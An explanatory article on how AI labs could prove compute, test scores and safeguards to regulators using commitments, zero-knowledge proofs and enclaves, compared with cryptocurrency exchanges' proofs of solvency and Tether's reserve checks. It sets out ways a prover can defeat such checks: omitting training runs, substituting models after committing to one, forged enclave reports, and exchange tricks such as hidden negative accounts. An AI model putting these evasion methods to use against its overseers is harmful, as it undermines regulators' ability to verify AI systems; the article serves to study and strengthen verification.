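# Proving properties of AI models to regulators without revealing weights or data

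## What labs would have to prove, and the two tools for proving it

Confidential verification of AI means proving a fact about an AI model to an outsider, such as a regulator or an auditor, while keeping the model secret. The most closely guarded part of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds. Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build the largest models (labs, for short), and the new rules depend on facts that only the lab can observe directly, such as how much computing a training run used. A regulator can take the lab's word or demand access to the model. Researchers are working on a third option, in which the lab provides evidence that an outsider can check without seeing the weights or the training data.

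Most of this work uses one of two technologies. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation on hidden data gave a stated result. An enclave is a protected area of a processor where a program can run out of reach of the machine's operator. The processor can sign a report of which program it loaded. With either tool, the party making the claim is the prover and the party checking it is the verifier. Cryptographers have long used these names, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) applies them to states that want to show each other that they are keeping an agreement.

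### Three claims and the laws behind them

Regulators may need to check claims that a model's training compute was above or below a threshold, that the model reached a given result on a test, and that a stated safeguard is in use.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators use it as a rough stand-in for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. Part of its appeal is that developers can estimate it before training starts. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

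That model would fall just over the European Union's threshold. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. That figure was still in force on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission must change the threshold when technology makes it out of date. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the figure, which dates from 2023, and that tens of models would probably cross it within months.

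The Commission normally learns of such a model from the company that made it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and must include the information needed to demonstrate this. In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the provider does not notify it and the Commission learns of the model another way, the Commission can designate the model itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

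The American state laws would not cover the 1.2 × 10^25 model, because their threshold is ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification after the original run, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York and Illinois copied both thresholds.

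None of the three states makes a lab publish or file its compute figure. In California the lab works out privately whether its model is over the threshold and acts accordingly. In New York, where the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement with an office of the state's Department of Financial Services. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The same office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law. California's legislators seem to have noticed the difficulty, because from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

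Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer in California must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A lab might report that its model answered only a few of 200 hard virology questions correctly, which is below the lab's own danger threshold. The lab chooses both the questions and the threshold. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

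Labs describe their safeguards in a "frontier AI framework", a document about how they handle catastrophic risk, including what protections they apply and how they secure unreleased weights. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. All three states also forbid materially false statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Claims about safeguards are harder to check than test scores. A test score belongs to one fixed set of weights, but a filter that blocks requests about weapons has to run on every request, so an outsider who checks it one day learns little about whether it runs the next.

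California and New York both start from the lab's own account of all these claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while empowering government to verify what they say. SB 53 develops the trust part much more fully than the verification part. It gives the state no express power to examine a model or a training log, though the attorney general can sue, and employees can report violations with protection against retaliation.

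Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the annual audit requirement follows on 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent audit with self-reported compliance under the California and New York laws and parts of the EU's AI Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the lab and the lab from making payment depend on the outcome. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the lab published.

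The lab still keeps a good deal of control. It may forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials, restrict note-taking, and require the auditor to read everything on the lab's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the lab publishes a redacted version and sends the same version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. An Illinois official in 2028 will therefore read an edited account by someone who saw the evidence but may not have been allowed to keep copies. This is better than relying on the lab's word, but the official still has to trust the auditor's observations and judgement. None of the three state laws mentions cryptographic proofs or enclaves. The closest provision is an Illinois requirement that labs provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims".

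### Why labs keep weights, architecture and data secret

A regulator could in principle demand everything and check for itself. Labs resist this, and they have a strong case for withholding the weights. Training a large model is expensive, but anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Iago Baumann, writing for the LexTech Institute in 2025, notes that companies often treat the weights as a trade secret and as their core proprietary asset. Theft can also endanger the public, and under the state laws, theft of a frontier model's weights is a reportable safety incident if it leads to death or injury. If a regulator kept copies of every lab's weights, there would be one more place to steal them from.

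Architecture, meaning the size and internal layout of the network, and the training recipe are smaller secrets, but a rival who knew either could skip a lot of trial and error. Even a detailed record of compute can reveal how a lab runs its machines. Training data may contain licensed, copyrighted or personal material, so a lab that opens it to an inspector could be handing over evidence for a lawsuit. Baumann lists copyright and the right to erasure among the matters a regulator might want to check.

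Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a lab that sees the questions of a dangerous-capability test in advance can train the model to do well or badly on them, and some questions are themselves hazardous or classified. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes work on audits that don't require the developer to share the model or the auditor to share the test. The problem is worse between governments, which face what Harack and colleagues call a "transparency-security tradeoff", where a state believes that the openness it needs to prove compliance will make it less secure.

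### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Both tools depend on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight in a file of a trillion gives a hash that looks unrelated to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash.

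A lab can use this to pin itself down without showing anything. Write H for the hash function, m for the weights, and r for a long random string that the lab keeps to itself. The lab publishes

c = H(m, r)

and c is its commitment. If the lab later reveals m and r, anyone can recompute the hash and compare. The lab cannot produce different weights that match, and cryptographers call this property binding. Until the lab reveals them, c gives nothing useful away, a property known as hiding. The random string matters most when the hidden data is easy to guess. If a lab committed to a test score between 0 and 100 without adding r, an outsider could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

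The hidden data is often a long list, such as the saved states of a model during training, and the lab wants to open one entry without opening the rest. A Merkle tree makes this possible. Suppose the list has eight entries, x1 to x8. The lab hashes each entry, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four hashes, and repeats the pairing to get two hashes and then one. The lab publishes this last hash, called the root, as its commitment to the whole list.

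To show that x3 is in the list, the lab reveals x3 and three hashes: that of x4, the joint hash of x1 and x2, and the joint hash of x5 to x8. The verifier hashes x3, combines the result with the hash of x4, combines that with the hash covering x1 and x2, and finally adds the hash covering the other half. If the outcome equals the published root, x3 was in the list when the lab committed to it. The work grows very slowly with the length of the list: one entry in a million takes about 20 hashes. (In practice the lab mixes a random string into each entry, for the same reason as before.)

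A commitment shows that data has not changed since the lab published the hash, but it cannot show that the data was accurate to begin with or that the list was complete. If a lab did eight training runs and built its Merkle tree from only seven, a regulator could not tell from the tree that one was missing.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a commitment reveals its contents, but a zero-knowledge proof lets the lab prove something about them without opening it.

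Say the lab has published a commitment c to its weights, and a regulator wants to know whether the model gives the output y on the input x. The statement to prove is: "I know weights that match c, and running the model with those weights on x gives y." The lab feeds its weights into a proving program, which produces a proof, usually a file far smaller than the weights. The regulator runs a checking program on c, x, y and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects. For this to be worth anything, the system needs three properties:

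- Completeness: if the statement is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts only with negligible probability. Designers commonly aim for less than one chance in 2^100.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing beyond the fact that the statement is true. Formally, someone without the weights could have simulated everything the verifier sees, so none of it can contain information about them.

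Soundness is the surprising one, since it seems that a verifier would have to redo the computation to catch a mistake. A classic test due to the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows why this is not so. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers). Suppose a prover claims that the product of matrices A and B is C, each with n rows and n columns. Redoing the multiplication the ordinary way takes n^3 multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a column r of n random numbers and check whether

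A(Br) = Cr.

This takes only about 3n^2 multiplications. If n is 10,000, that is roughly 3,000 times less work than recomputing C. These systems generally calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime p. In that case, if even one entry of C is wrong, the check passes with probability at most 1/p, which for a prime near 2^61 is less than one in a billion billion. The prover cannot tailor a false C to pass, because it has to fix C before it learns r.

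In Freivalds's test, the verifier sees all three matrices, so nothing is secret. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar random checks to committed values and add more randomness so that the answers reveal nothing about those values. Usually the prover also derives the random challenges by hashing its own earlier messages, and it cannot steer the hash output to its advantage. The verifier then doesn't need to send any challenges, and anyone can check the finished proof later. Baumann suggests SNARKs, a family of compact proofs of this kind, as a likely basis for regulatory use.

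A proof that reveals nothing beyond the statement still reveals the statement, so a lab that proves thousands of outputs has disclosed thousands of outputs. Even when the mathematics is right, the guarantee covers only the equations that the software checks. If a programmer leaves out one constraint, the system may accept proofs of false claims while appearing to work perfectly.

The practical obstacle has been speed. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving a model's output has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than computing it, though several groups have narrowed the gap in the past two years.

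### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave avoids that overhead by running the ordinary computation at close to normal speed and providing evidence of where it ran. Enclaves are technically called trusted execution environments, and cloud companies sell the same idea as "confidential computing". The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other software, including the operating system and anything else the machine's operator controls, from reading or altering it.

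From outside, an enclave looks like any other computer that sends messages, so a verifier needs some evidence that it is real. The evidence is called attestation, and it works in steps:

1. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The processor puts the measurement, the random number and, if wanted, a hash of the program's result into a report. It signs the report with a private key held in the hardware. Only the holder of the private key can make such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
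4. The verifier checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The manufacturer has signed a certificate for that key, often through one or two intermediate keys, and the chain ends at a root key that the manufacturer guards and whose public half it publishes.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with the one it expects, ideally after reading the source code and building the program itself.

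If everything matches, the verifier knows which program the chip loaded. What the verifier can conclude about an AI model depends on that program. Suppose it takes in encrypted weights, hashes them, runs a test and releases only the score and the hash. The signed report then ties the score to those weights, and neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. If the program skips the hashing, the report shows that some model got the score but not which one.

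According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a verifier has to trust the company that designed and made the chip, and the way it manages its keys. The summary adds that current products give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which researchers have used to extract attestation keys. This matters a great deal when the machine is in the inspected party's building. The weights of the most powerful models fill several terabytes of memory, and the summary describes present enclave technology as generally unsuitable for running or training them at scale.

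| | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave attestation |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier trusts | The cryptography, and the software that turns the claim into equations | The chip's designer and manufacturer, their handling of keys, the physical protection of the machine, and the code inside the enclave |
| Cost | Much more computing than the task itself, though the gap is narrowing | Little extra computing, but it needs chips with the feature and fits the largest models poorly |
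| What stays hidden | Everything under the commitment, except what the statement gives away | Weights and test questions, even from the machine's operator, for as long as the enclave holds |

A lab can produce a zero-knowledge proof on any machine, because the verifier doesn't have to trust the machine. Enclave reports depend on the hardware keeping its signing key secret. Someone who extracts the key can forge reports of computations that never took place, and these are indistinguishable from genuine ones.

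### Three questions to ask of any proof

A computer can prove that the model with commitment c answered 12 of these 200 questions correctly, with this prompt and this scoring program, but it cannot prove that the model is safe. Deciding what the score implies about safety takes human judgement, which cryptography cannot replace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about both thresholds and tests: even after verifying that a model used fewer than X operations or scored below Y, one still needs a separate analysis of whether the rule addresses the danger. Another failure, prover-chosen scope, occurs when the party under inspection decides what the inspection covers. The state laws invite this by letting labs pick their own tests. An implementation fault, such as a missing constraint, can also make the statement in the software differ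 from the one in the press release.

A proof has to be tied to the real model or the real run. Otherwise, a lab could commit to a well-behaved model, prove an excellent result about it and sell its customers something else. A commitment alone doesn't prevent this substitution, so somebody has to connect the committed weights with the weights that answer the public's requests. Participants at the AViD workshop gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, since an auditor could then tell whether earlier test results still apply. Even with that connection, a proof that holds only for the moment of the check may not apply the following week, because the lab may have updated its model.

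Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into two parts. The first is to check that the computing a lab declares happened as described and meets the rules. The second is to check that there was no large undeclared computing, either in data centres the verifier knows about or in hidden ones. Proofs and attestations fit the first part well, but they reveal little about a training run that the lab never committed to, a failure known as omission. To find such a run, Baker and colleagues turn to evidence from outside the lab's own records, including power meters, devices that tap the cables between chips, protected whistleblowers and national intelligence services.

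Omissions matter more when a lab claims that its training compute was below a threshold than when it claims to have exceeded one. A lab can prove that a model used more than 10^25 FLOP by showing just enough of its training log for the total to pass that line. A lab that wants to avoid regulation has to prove that its model used less, so it must account for every run that went into the model. Under the state laws, that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

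## How cryptocurrency exchanges prove they can repay customers

Cryptocurrency exchanges have been trying to prove publicly that they can repay their customers since about 2014. Many customers leave their coins with an exchange, much as they would leave money with a bank, and several exchanges have lost the coins and gone bankrupt. To reassure customers, an exchange has to show that it holds at least as much as it owes them. It therefore has to account for every debt, just as a lab that claims to be under a compute threshold has to account for every run.

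An exchange can prove its assets more easily than its debts to customers. A blockchain is a public ledger that shows how many coins each address holds, and an exchange can show that it controls an address by signing a message with that address's private key. The debts are recorded only in the exchange's own database. Because exchanges pool customers' coins in a few large addresses, the blockchain doesn't show how many coins each customer is owed. Evidence about the assets alone is called a proof of reserves. Combined with a proof of liabilities, which covers the debts to customers, it becomes a proof of solvency, though exchanges often call this a "proof of reserves" too.

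### A Merkle tree that carries balances

The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed the first cryptographic proof of liabilities. It uses a Merkle tree in which every node stores a number of coins as well as a hash. Suppose an exchange has three customers: Alice with 40 coins, Bob with 25 and Carol with 35.

1. For each customer, the exchange hashes the balance, the customer's ID and a random string. The hash and the balance together form that customer's entry.
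2. The exchange joins Alice's entry to Bob's. The new node carries their sum, 65, and a hash of both balances and both hashes.
3. It joins this node to Carol's entry in the same way. The result is the root, which carries the total of 100, and the exchange publishes it.

To check his balance, Bob needs his random string, Alice's entry and Carol's entry. He rebuilds his own entry, adds 25 to 40 to get 65 and hashes, then adds 35 to get 100 and hashes again. He compares the result with the published root. If the exchange had recorded his balance as 5 coins, he could not reach the same root. Once the total is fixed at 100, the exchange shows that it controls addresses holding at least 100 coins.

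In the process, Bob learns Alice's exact balance, though not her name, and the public learns the exchange's total. Dagher, Bünz and colleagues (2015) note in *Provisions* that some exchanges, including Kraken, gave such leaks as a reason to hire a trusted auditor instead.

The exchange can also cheat by inventing a customer with a negative balance. If it places an account with a balance of minus 30 next to Carol's, the total falls to 70. Alice and Bob see only that the other half of the tree adds up to 5, which looks normal. Carol would see the minus 30 beside her entry, but in a large tree the exchange can surround the false account with other invented accounts, so real customers see only positive sums. In a scheme that hides balances for privacy, no customer could spot the negative balance.

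A range proof rules this out. It is a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies between zero and some maximum. One way to build it is to commit to each binary digit of the balance, prove that every digit b is 0 or 1 (which is the same as proving that b(b − 1) = 0), and prove that

balance = b0 + 2·b1 + 4·b2 + 8·b3 + …

Alice's 40 passes, because 40 = 32 + 8. No choice of digits gives minus 30. Modulo the prime q that Provisions uses, minus 30 is the same as q − 30, but that number is 78 decimal digits long and the range proof leaves room for only 51 binary ones. (That is enough to count every bitcoin that can ever exist in hundred-millionths.)

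### Hiding the balances, the total and the addresses

Provisions was a design for proving solvency without revealing any balance, either total or any of the exchange's addresses. It replaces the tree with a list of Pedersen commitments, a kind of commitment that anyone can add up without opening. Let g and h be two fixed public elements of a mathematical group. To commit to a balance v, the exchange picks a random number r and publishes g^v · h^r. Multiplying commitments adds the balances inside them:

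(g^40 · h^r1) × (g^25 · h^r2) × (g^35 · h^r3) = g^100 · h^(r1 + r2 + r3)

The right-hand side is a commitment to 100, so anyone can compute a commitment to the exchange's total debts without learning the total. The exchange attaches a range proof to each customer's commitment and privately gives each customer the information needed to check their own commitment.

To prove its assets, the exchange picks a large set of blockchain addresses that includes both its own and strangers'. It commits to a number and proves in zero knowledge that this number is the sum of the balances at the addresses whose private keys it knows, without revealing which addresses those are. It then computes a commitment to the difference between its assets and debts and proves that the difference is zero or, in a slight variant, positive.

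Dagher and colleagues tested this on one server with up to 2 million customers, roughly the number the exchange Coinbase claimed at the time, and sets of up to 500,000 addresses. They reported that a full proof took a few hours of computing and less than 20 GB of data, so a large exchange could have run it every day in 2015. Checking the whole proof takes about as long as making it, but a customer could check their own entry in under 10 milliseconds.

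However, an exchange can prove that it knows the private keys to coins it doesn't own. An investor might use their keys to help an exchange pass its proof without ever intending to let customers have the coins. Dagher and colleagues call this problem fundamental, but they offer an extension that detects when two exchanges count the same coins. Each exchange publishes a scrambled value for every key it used, and a shared key produces the same value on both lists. This works only if all the exchanges make their proofs at the same point in the blockchain's history, because otherwise they could move the coins to a new address between proofs.

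### Smaller proofs

Provisions produces gigabytes of data mainly because it publishes commitments and a range proof for every customer. Deng, Khabbazian and Clark (2024), in *Xiezhi*, shrink this by packing whole lists into polynomials. For any list of numbers there is a polynomial that takes those values at agreed points, and the exchange can commit to the polynomial with one short value however long the list is. (The method needs a one-off setup that involves a secret number, and anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs. Provisions has no such weakness.) The proof has five parts:

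1. Keys: the exchange proves that it knows the private keys to some of the addresses on a public list, and commits to the result. Bitcoin and Ethereum keys use a different elliptic curve from the one that suits compact proofs, which makes this part slow, but the exchange can reuse it.
2. Assets: the exchange adds up the balances at those addresses into a hidden total.
3. Liabilities: it splits every customer's balance into binary digits, proves that none is negative and adds them up into a second hidden total.
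4. Users: it opens the committed list at each customer's own position, and the customer checks the ID and the balance there.
5. Solvency: it subtracts liabilities from assets and gives a range proof that the difference is at least zero. An exchange with 110 coins and debts of 100 would prove that a hidden 10 is not negative.

On a desktop computer, the keys part took about 600 seconds for 16,384 addresses and produced a proof of about 14 MB. The assets part, which the exchange repeats each time, took 434 milliseconds and produced a 2 KB proof. With 32-bit balances, the liabilities proof stays under 10 KB, and an auditor can verify it in under 8 milliseconds regardless of the number of customers. The keys part scales worst, because doubling the number of addresses quadruples the time. At that rate, it would take about six and a half days for the 500,000 addresses in the Provisions tests, though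 Deng and colleagues point to a known technique that should greatly reduce this.

Deng and colleagues compare their liabilities proof with the one that Binance, a very large exchange, was using. According to Binance's own test results, its proof took 1.5 days on 100 servers for 100 million accounts. Deng and colleagues estimate that theirs would take less than ten minutes on the same machines, but they extrapolate from much smaller tests, the largest of which had about a million customers.

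Binance uses a less specialised method, described in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026). The exchange puts the balances in an ordinary Merkle tree and makes a compact zero-knowledge proof (a SNARK) that the entries add up to the claimed total. A 32-core machine reportedly needs about a minute for every 700 customers. The paper describes the systems at OKX, Gate.io and Kraken as adaptations of Binance's.

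Exchanges' proofs have also become faster. Obici's *PoRv2* describes a system that the security firm OtterSec built for the Backpack exchange, starting from OKX's design. It covers 750,000 customers in eight minutes on a laptop and produces a final proof smaller than 500 KB. OtterSec and Backpack planned to make a new proof every 24 hours.

### Why customers have to check

All these proofs cover only the list that the exchange committed to. If the exchange leaves Bob out, the total is 75, all the remaining balances are positive, and the proof is still valid. When someone verifies a complete proof with OtterSec's software, it prints a warning that it cannot guarantee that all users were included, so Bob has to check for himself that he is on the list.

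Suppose the exchange leaves out m customers, and each of them checks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of them checks is (1 − p)^m, so the chance that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 1% and m = 100, the chance of detection is about 63%. With 500 missing customers, it is over 99%. *LPOR* (Kim, Bator and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but assumes, without measuring, that only 0.01% to 0.1% of customers do a Merkle check, which reduces the chance of detecting 100 omissions to between 1% and 10%. It proposes making checks easier by publishing every balance as a set of anonymous tokens that anyone can add up. For example, 3.12 bitcoin becomes three tokens of 1, one of 0.1 and two of 0.01.

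Even low rates of checking would be enough to expose a large fraud if the exchange picked its victims at random. If an exchange with 10 million customers left out 1% of them, and one customer in 10,000 checked, it would almost certainly get caught. But in the formula, the risk depends on the number of accounts left out, not their balances. An exchange can therefore hide more debt at less risk by zeroing one large account than a thousand small ones, unless large customers check more often. Dagher and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that they do.

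The weak point is the assumption that customers check independently that their balances are included. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) points out that customers usually begin a check on the exchange's own website, so the exchange knows who is interested. It can then leave out customers who have never checked. A single complaint also achieves little, because customers often misread a snapshot if they have traded since it was taken, and the exchange can dismiss a lone accuser on social media as confused or malicious.

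Jump Crypto modelled both effects, assuming that 5% of customers know how to check and a fifth of those do, so 1% of all customers check. The table shows how many customers an exchange could leave out and still have a 90% chance of going undetected.

| How well the exchange avoids customers who might check | One complaint exposes it | Ten complaints needed | Fifty complaints needed |
|---|---|---|---|
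| Picks at random | 10 | 624 | 4,122 |
| Halves their share among its victims | 21 | 1,246 | 8,240 |
| Cuts their share by 90% | 105 | 6,223 | 41,183 |
| Cuts their share by 99% | 1,054 | 62,214 | 411,795 |

Jump Crypto doesn't claim that the bottom right corner is realistic. I would put more weight on the first column, where good prediction alone increases the number a hundredfold. An exchange can do better still by delaying its answers. If it takes a day to send each customer their proof, it has time to restore that customer's balance, remove someone else's and build a new tree. Publishing the root before anyone asks prevents this. The firm also suggests moving checks off the exchange's platform, setting up a proper complaints process, and having auditors or regulators open accounts undercover.

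Some customers may not want to check. Mohamed and Karame describe a deal in which the exchange records Alice's balance as zero instead of 40 coins and promises her priority if withdrawals become difficult. The exchange's stated debts fall from 100 coins to 60, and nobody complains. Alice risks very little, since she can change her mind at any time, run the check and claim that the exchange cheated her. Mohamed and Karame propose requiring a customer's digital signature on every change to their balance and letting auditors verify all the signatures at once. Alice would then have to sign a real withdrawal to hide her coins, and she could no longer claim that she had been cheated.

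The drawback is that customers would need their own signing keys. Dagher and colleagues observe that people leave coins with exchanges largely to avoid looking after keys. Because these customers log in with passwords, one who finds a wrong balance has no cryptographic evidence of the right one, and an outsider can't tell an honest complaint from a false one. This is a serious weakness, but an exchange at least has customers who can check their own entries and who lose money if those entries are missing. When an AI lab leaves a training run out of its records, no outsider has an entry of their own to check.

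### Faults in working systems

Exchanges have also made mistakes in the cryptography. In *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges*, Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji (2022) found exploitable faults in the liability proofs of several high-profile exchanges. Some used SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have found collisions (two inputs with the same hash). Others cut their hashes to 8 bytes. An ordinary computer can find a collision in a hash that short in about 4 billion attempts, and an exchange could then use one entry to satisfy two customers.

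Chalkias and colleagues also found systems that put the wrong inputs into the Merkle tree. Such an error can let an exchange hide much of what it owes. In Maxwell's original tree, as Dagher and colleagues describe it, each join hashes the sum and the two hashes below it, but not the two balances separately. The exchange in the example can therefore publish a total of 40 instead of 100. It tells Alice that Bob and Carol have nothing, Bob that Alice has 15 and Carol has nothing, and Carol that the other two have 5 between them. All three customers' checks pass, because each sum comes to 40 and no hash depends on how a sum is divided. Hashing the two balances separately, as in the steps given earlier, prevents this.

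Their list includes two more faults. The first is that some exchanges misused the public bulletin board, where everyone should see the same root. If customers don't all see one root, the exchange can give each of them a different tree. The second is that some systems did not guarantee unique user IDs. When two customers both have 25 coins, the exchange can then include a single entry of 25 and show it to both, which Deng and colleagues call a clash attack. Labelling each entry with something unique to the customer, such as a hash of their email address, prevents this.

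Zero-knowledge proofs don't remove this kind of risk. Binance announced its new system on 10 February 2023, and four days later the security firm Hacken finished its *Independent Security Analysis Report for Binance* (Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues, 2023). Because Binance lends to its customers, the proof has to show that nobody owes more than they own. The program used a list of prices to value each customer's assets and debts, but Hacken found that it never checked whether those prices were within a sensible range. A very high price caused the calculation to overflow, which let a customer pass the check with debts they could not cover. Binance could have created false debts to reduce the assets it needed, just as it could with the invented account with minus 30 coins. The prices were public, so a careful observer might have noticed an absurd one. Hacken rated the fault critical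 and reported that Binance had fixed it.

Lending can make these proofs misleading even when the code is correct. The systems generally allow a customer to have a negative balance in one coin if their other coins cover it. An exchange could invent a customer who owes it 30 bitcoin and holds enough of a token that the exchange can create itself. The exchange would then appear to owe its customers 30 fewer bitcoin than it does. The developer Enrico Bottazzi criticised Binance's proof and suggested adding information about each customer's collateral. ForkLog reported that Binance had already proposed something similar.

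### What exchanges publish

A proof helps outsiders only if the exchange publishes enough for them to run the check. For *Don't Trust, Verify the Proof-of-Reserves*, Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, followed several exchanges' instructions and ran their code. He judged two of them satisfactory. OKX provided data and working code, but the signatures from its addresses covered only the message "I am an OKX address.", which contains no date, so they could have been old. BitMEX's check also worked, but only for bitcoin. Kraken had a web page for customers but no full proof to download and no code for verifying one. Deribit described its algorithms, but users had to program them themselves.

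Monperrus also lists Binance and Coinbase among the exchanges that provide no proof at all. This is wrong about Binance, at least since February 2023, when it released the code that Hacken examined. Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange on 29 October 2026, and customers then withdrew a net $4.72 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). On 2 November, Binance used the same system to publish a zero-knowledge proof that it held at least one coin for every coin it owed in ten cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Ethereum.

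The details come from Basis Desk's *Binance Releases ZK Reserve Proof After Hack* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's report. The proof described Binance's position at midnight on 31 October, and co-chief executive Yi He said that each proof takes 40 to 50 hours to generate. Binance said that it had replaced 90% of the missing balances by 31 October and 95% by the next day, and that the rest were in coins that are harder to buy. If the ten cryptocurrencies in the proof were fully backed, the shortfall was in the coins that Binance had left out. Holders of those coins had to wait for a later snapshot.

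Customers could check their own entries with Binance's desktop program, whose source code is public. Dagher and colleagues had advised against relying on an exchange's own tool, although anyone able to read the code could write another. Later in the month, Binance published a new snapshot before the matching proofs were ready, so customers at first had to trust its figures for what it owed. Basis Desk's *Binance Covers $6.3B Exploit, Awaits ZK Reserves Proof* (2026) reported on 13 November that the page showed 104.3% backing for Tether, a coin pegged to the dollar, with a surplus of 1.06 billion coins.

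Some exchanges publish proofs of reserves much less often than others. Crypto.com released one in December 2022, when its chief executive called it an important step towards restoring trust. According to *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years* (Wise, 2026), the company has not released another since, while other exchanges publish theirs monthly.

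## Reserve reports that misled customers

Crypto.com's report of December 2022 came from Mazars, an international accounting firm that stopped working for crypto companies a week later. Reports like this are simpler than the cryptographic systems. An outside firm compares a company's assets and debts on a single day and reports the result. Some of these reports were accurate about what they covered, but customers took them to show much more.

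### Tether's two checks

A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep its price fixed, usually at one dollar, by holding a dollar for each token. This reverses the exchanges' problem, because anyone can count the tokens, which are the issuer's debts, but only the issuer and its banks can see the dollars in its bank accounts.

Tether, which launched its dollar token in 2014, told customers that it held a dollar for every token and underwent regular professional audits. It shared owners and top executives with Bitfinex, a large exchange. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated both companies. Its October 2021 order settling the Tether case, *In the Matter of Tether Holdings Limited*, describes two occasions when an outside firm looked at the reserves.

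The first check was on 15 September 2017, a date that Tether chose. About 442 million tokens were in circulation. That summer, the dollars held in trust for Tether, in an account under its general counsel's name, never exceeded $61.5 million, or about 14 cents per token. Bitfinex held most of the rest, mixed with its own money and its customers'. On the day of the check, Tether opened a new bank account and Bitfinex moved $382,064,782 into it, just enough to cover the remaining tokens. The New York Attorney General found that the money arrived the same morning that the accounting firm Friedman verified the balance, according to The Block's *Bitfinex, Tether settle with New York's Attorney General for $18.5 million* (2021).

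For the second check, a law firm compared the balances of two of Tether's bank accounts with the number of tokens on 1 June 2018. It relied on information that Tether supplied or that was public on the blockchain. In October, Tether announced that the firm had confirmed full backing after a "random date balance inspection".

By then Bitfinex was struggling to get its money out of a payment processor registered in Panama. The two companies shared a finance chief, who had told the processor in August that "we have too much money with you and almost nothing elsewhere". On 1 November, Tether said that dollars in its bank accounts fully backed its tokens. That month it sent $625 million of its reserves to Bitfinex. In exchange, the processor made a ledger entry moving $625 million from Bitfinex to Tether, although the CFTC thinks it likely that neither company could withdraw that money at the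 time. According to the Attorney General, the tokens stopped being fully backed on 2 November.

The CFTC also found that Tether's own accounts held enough dollars to cover its tokens on 218 of 791 days (27.6%) between September 2016 and November 2018. Two checks in that period did not reveal this to customers.

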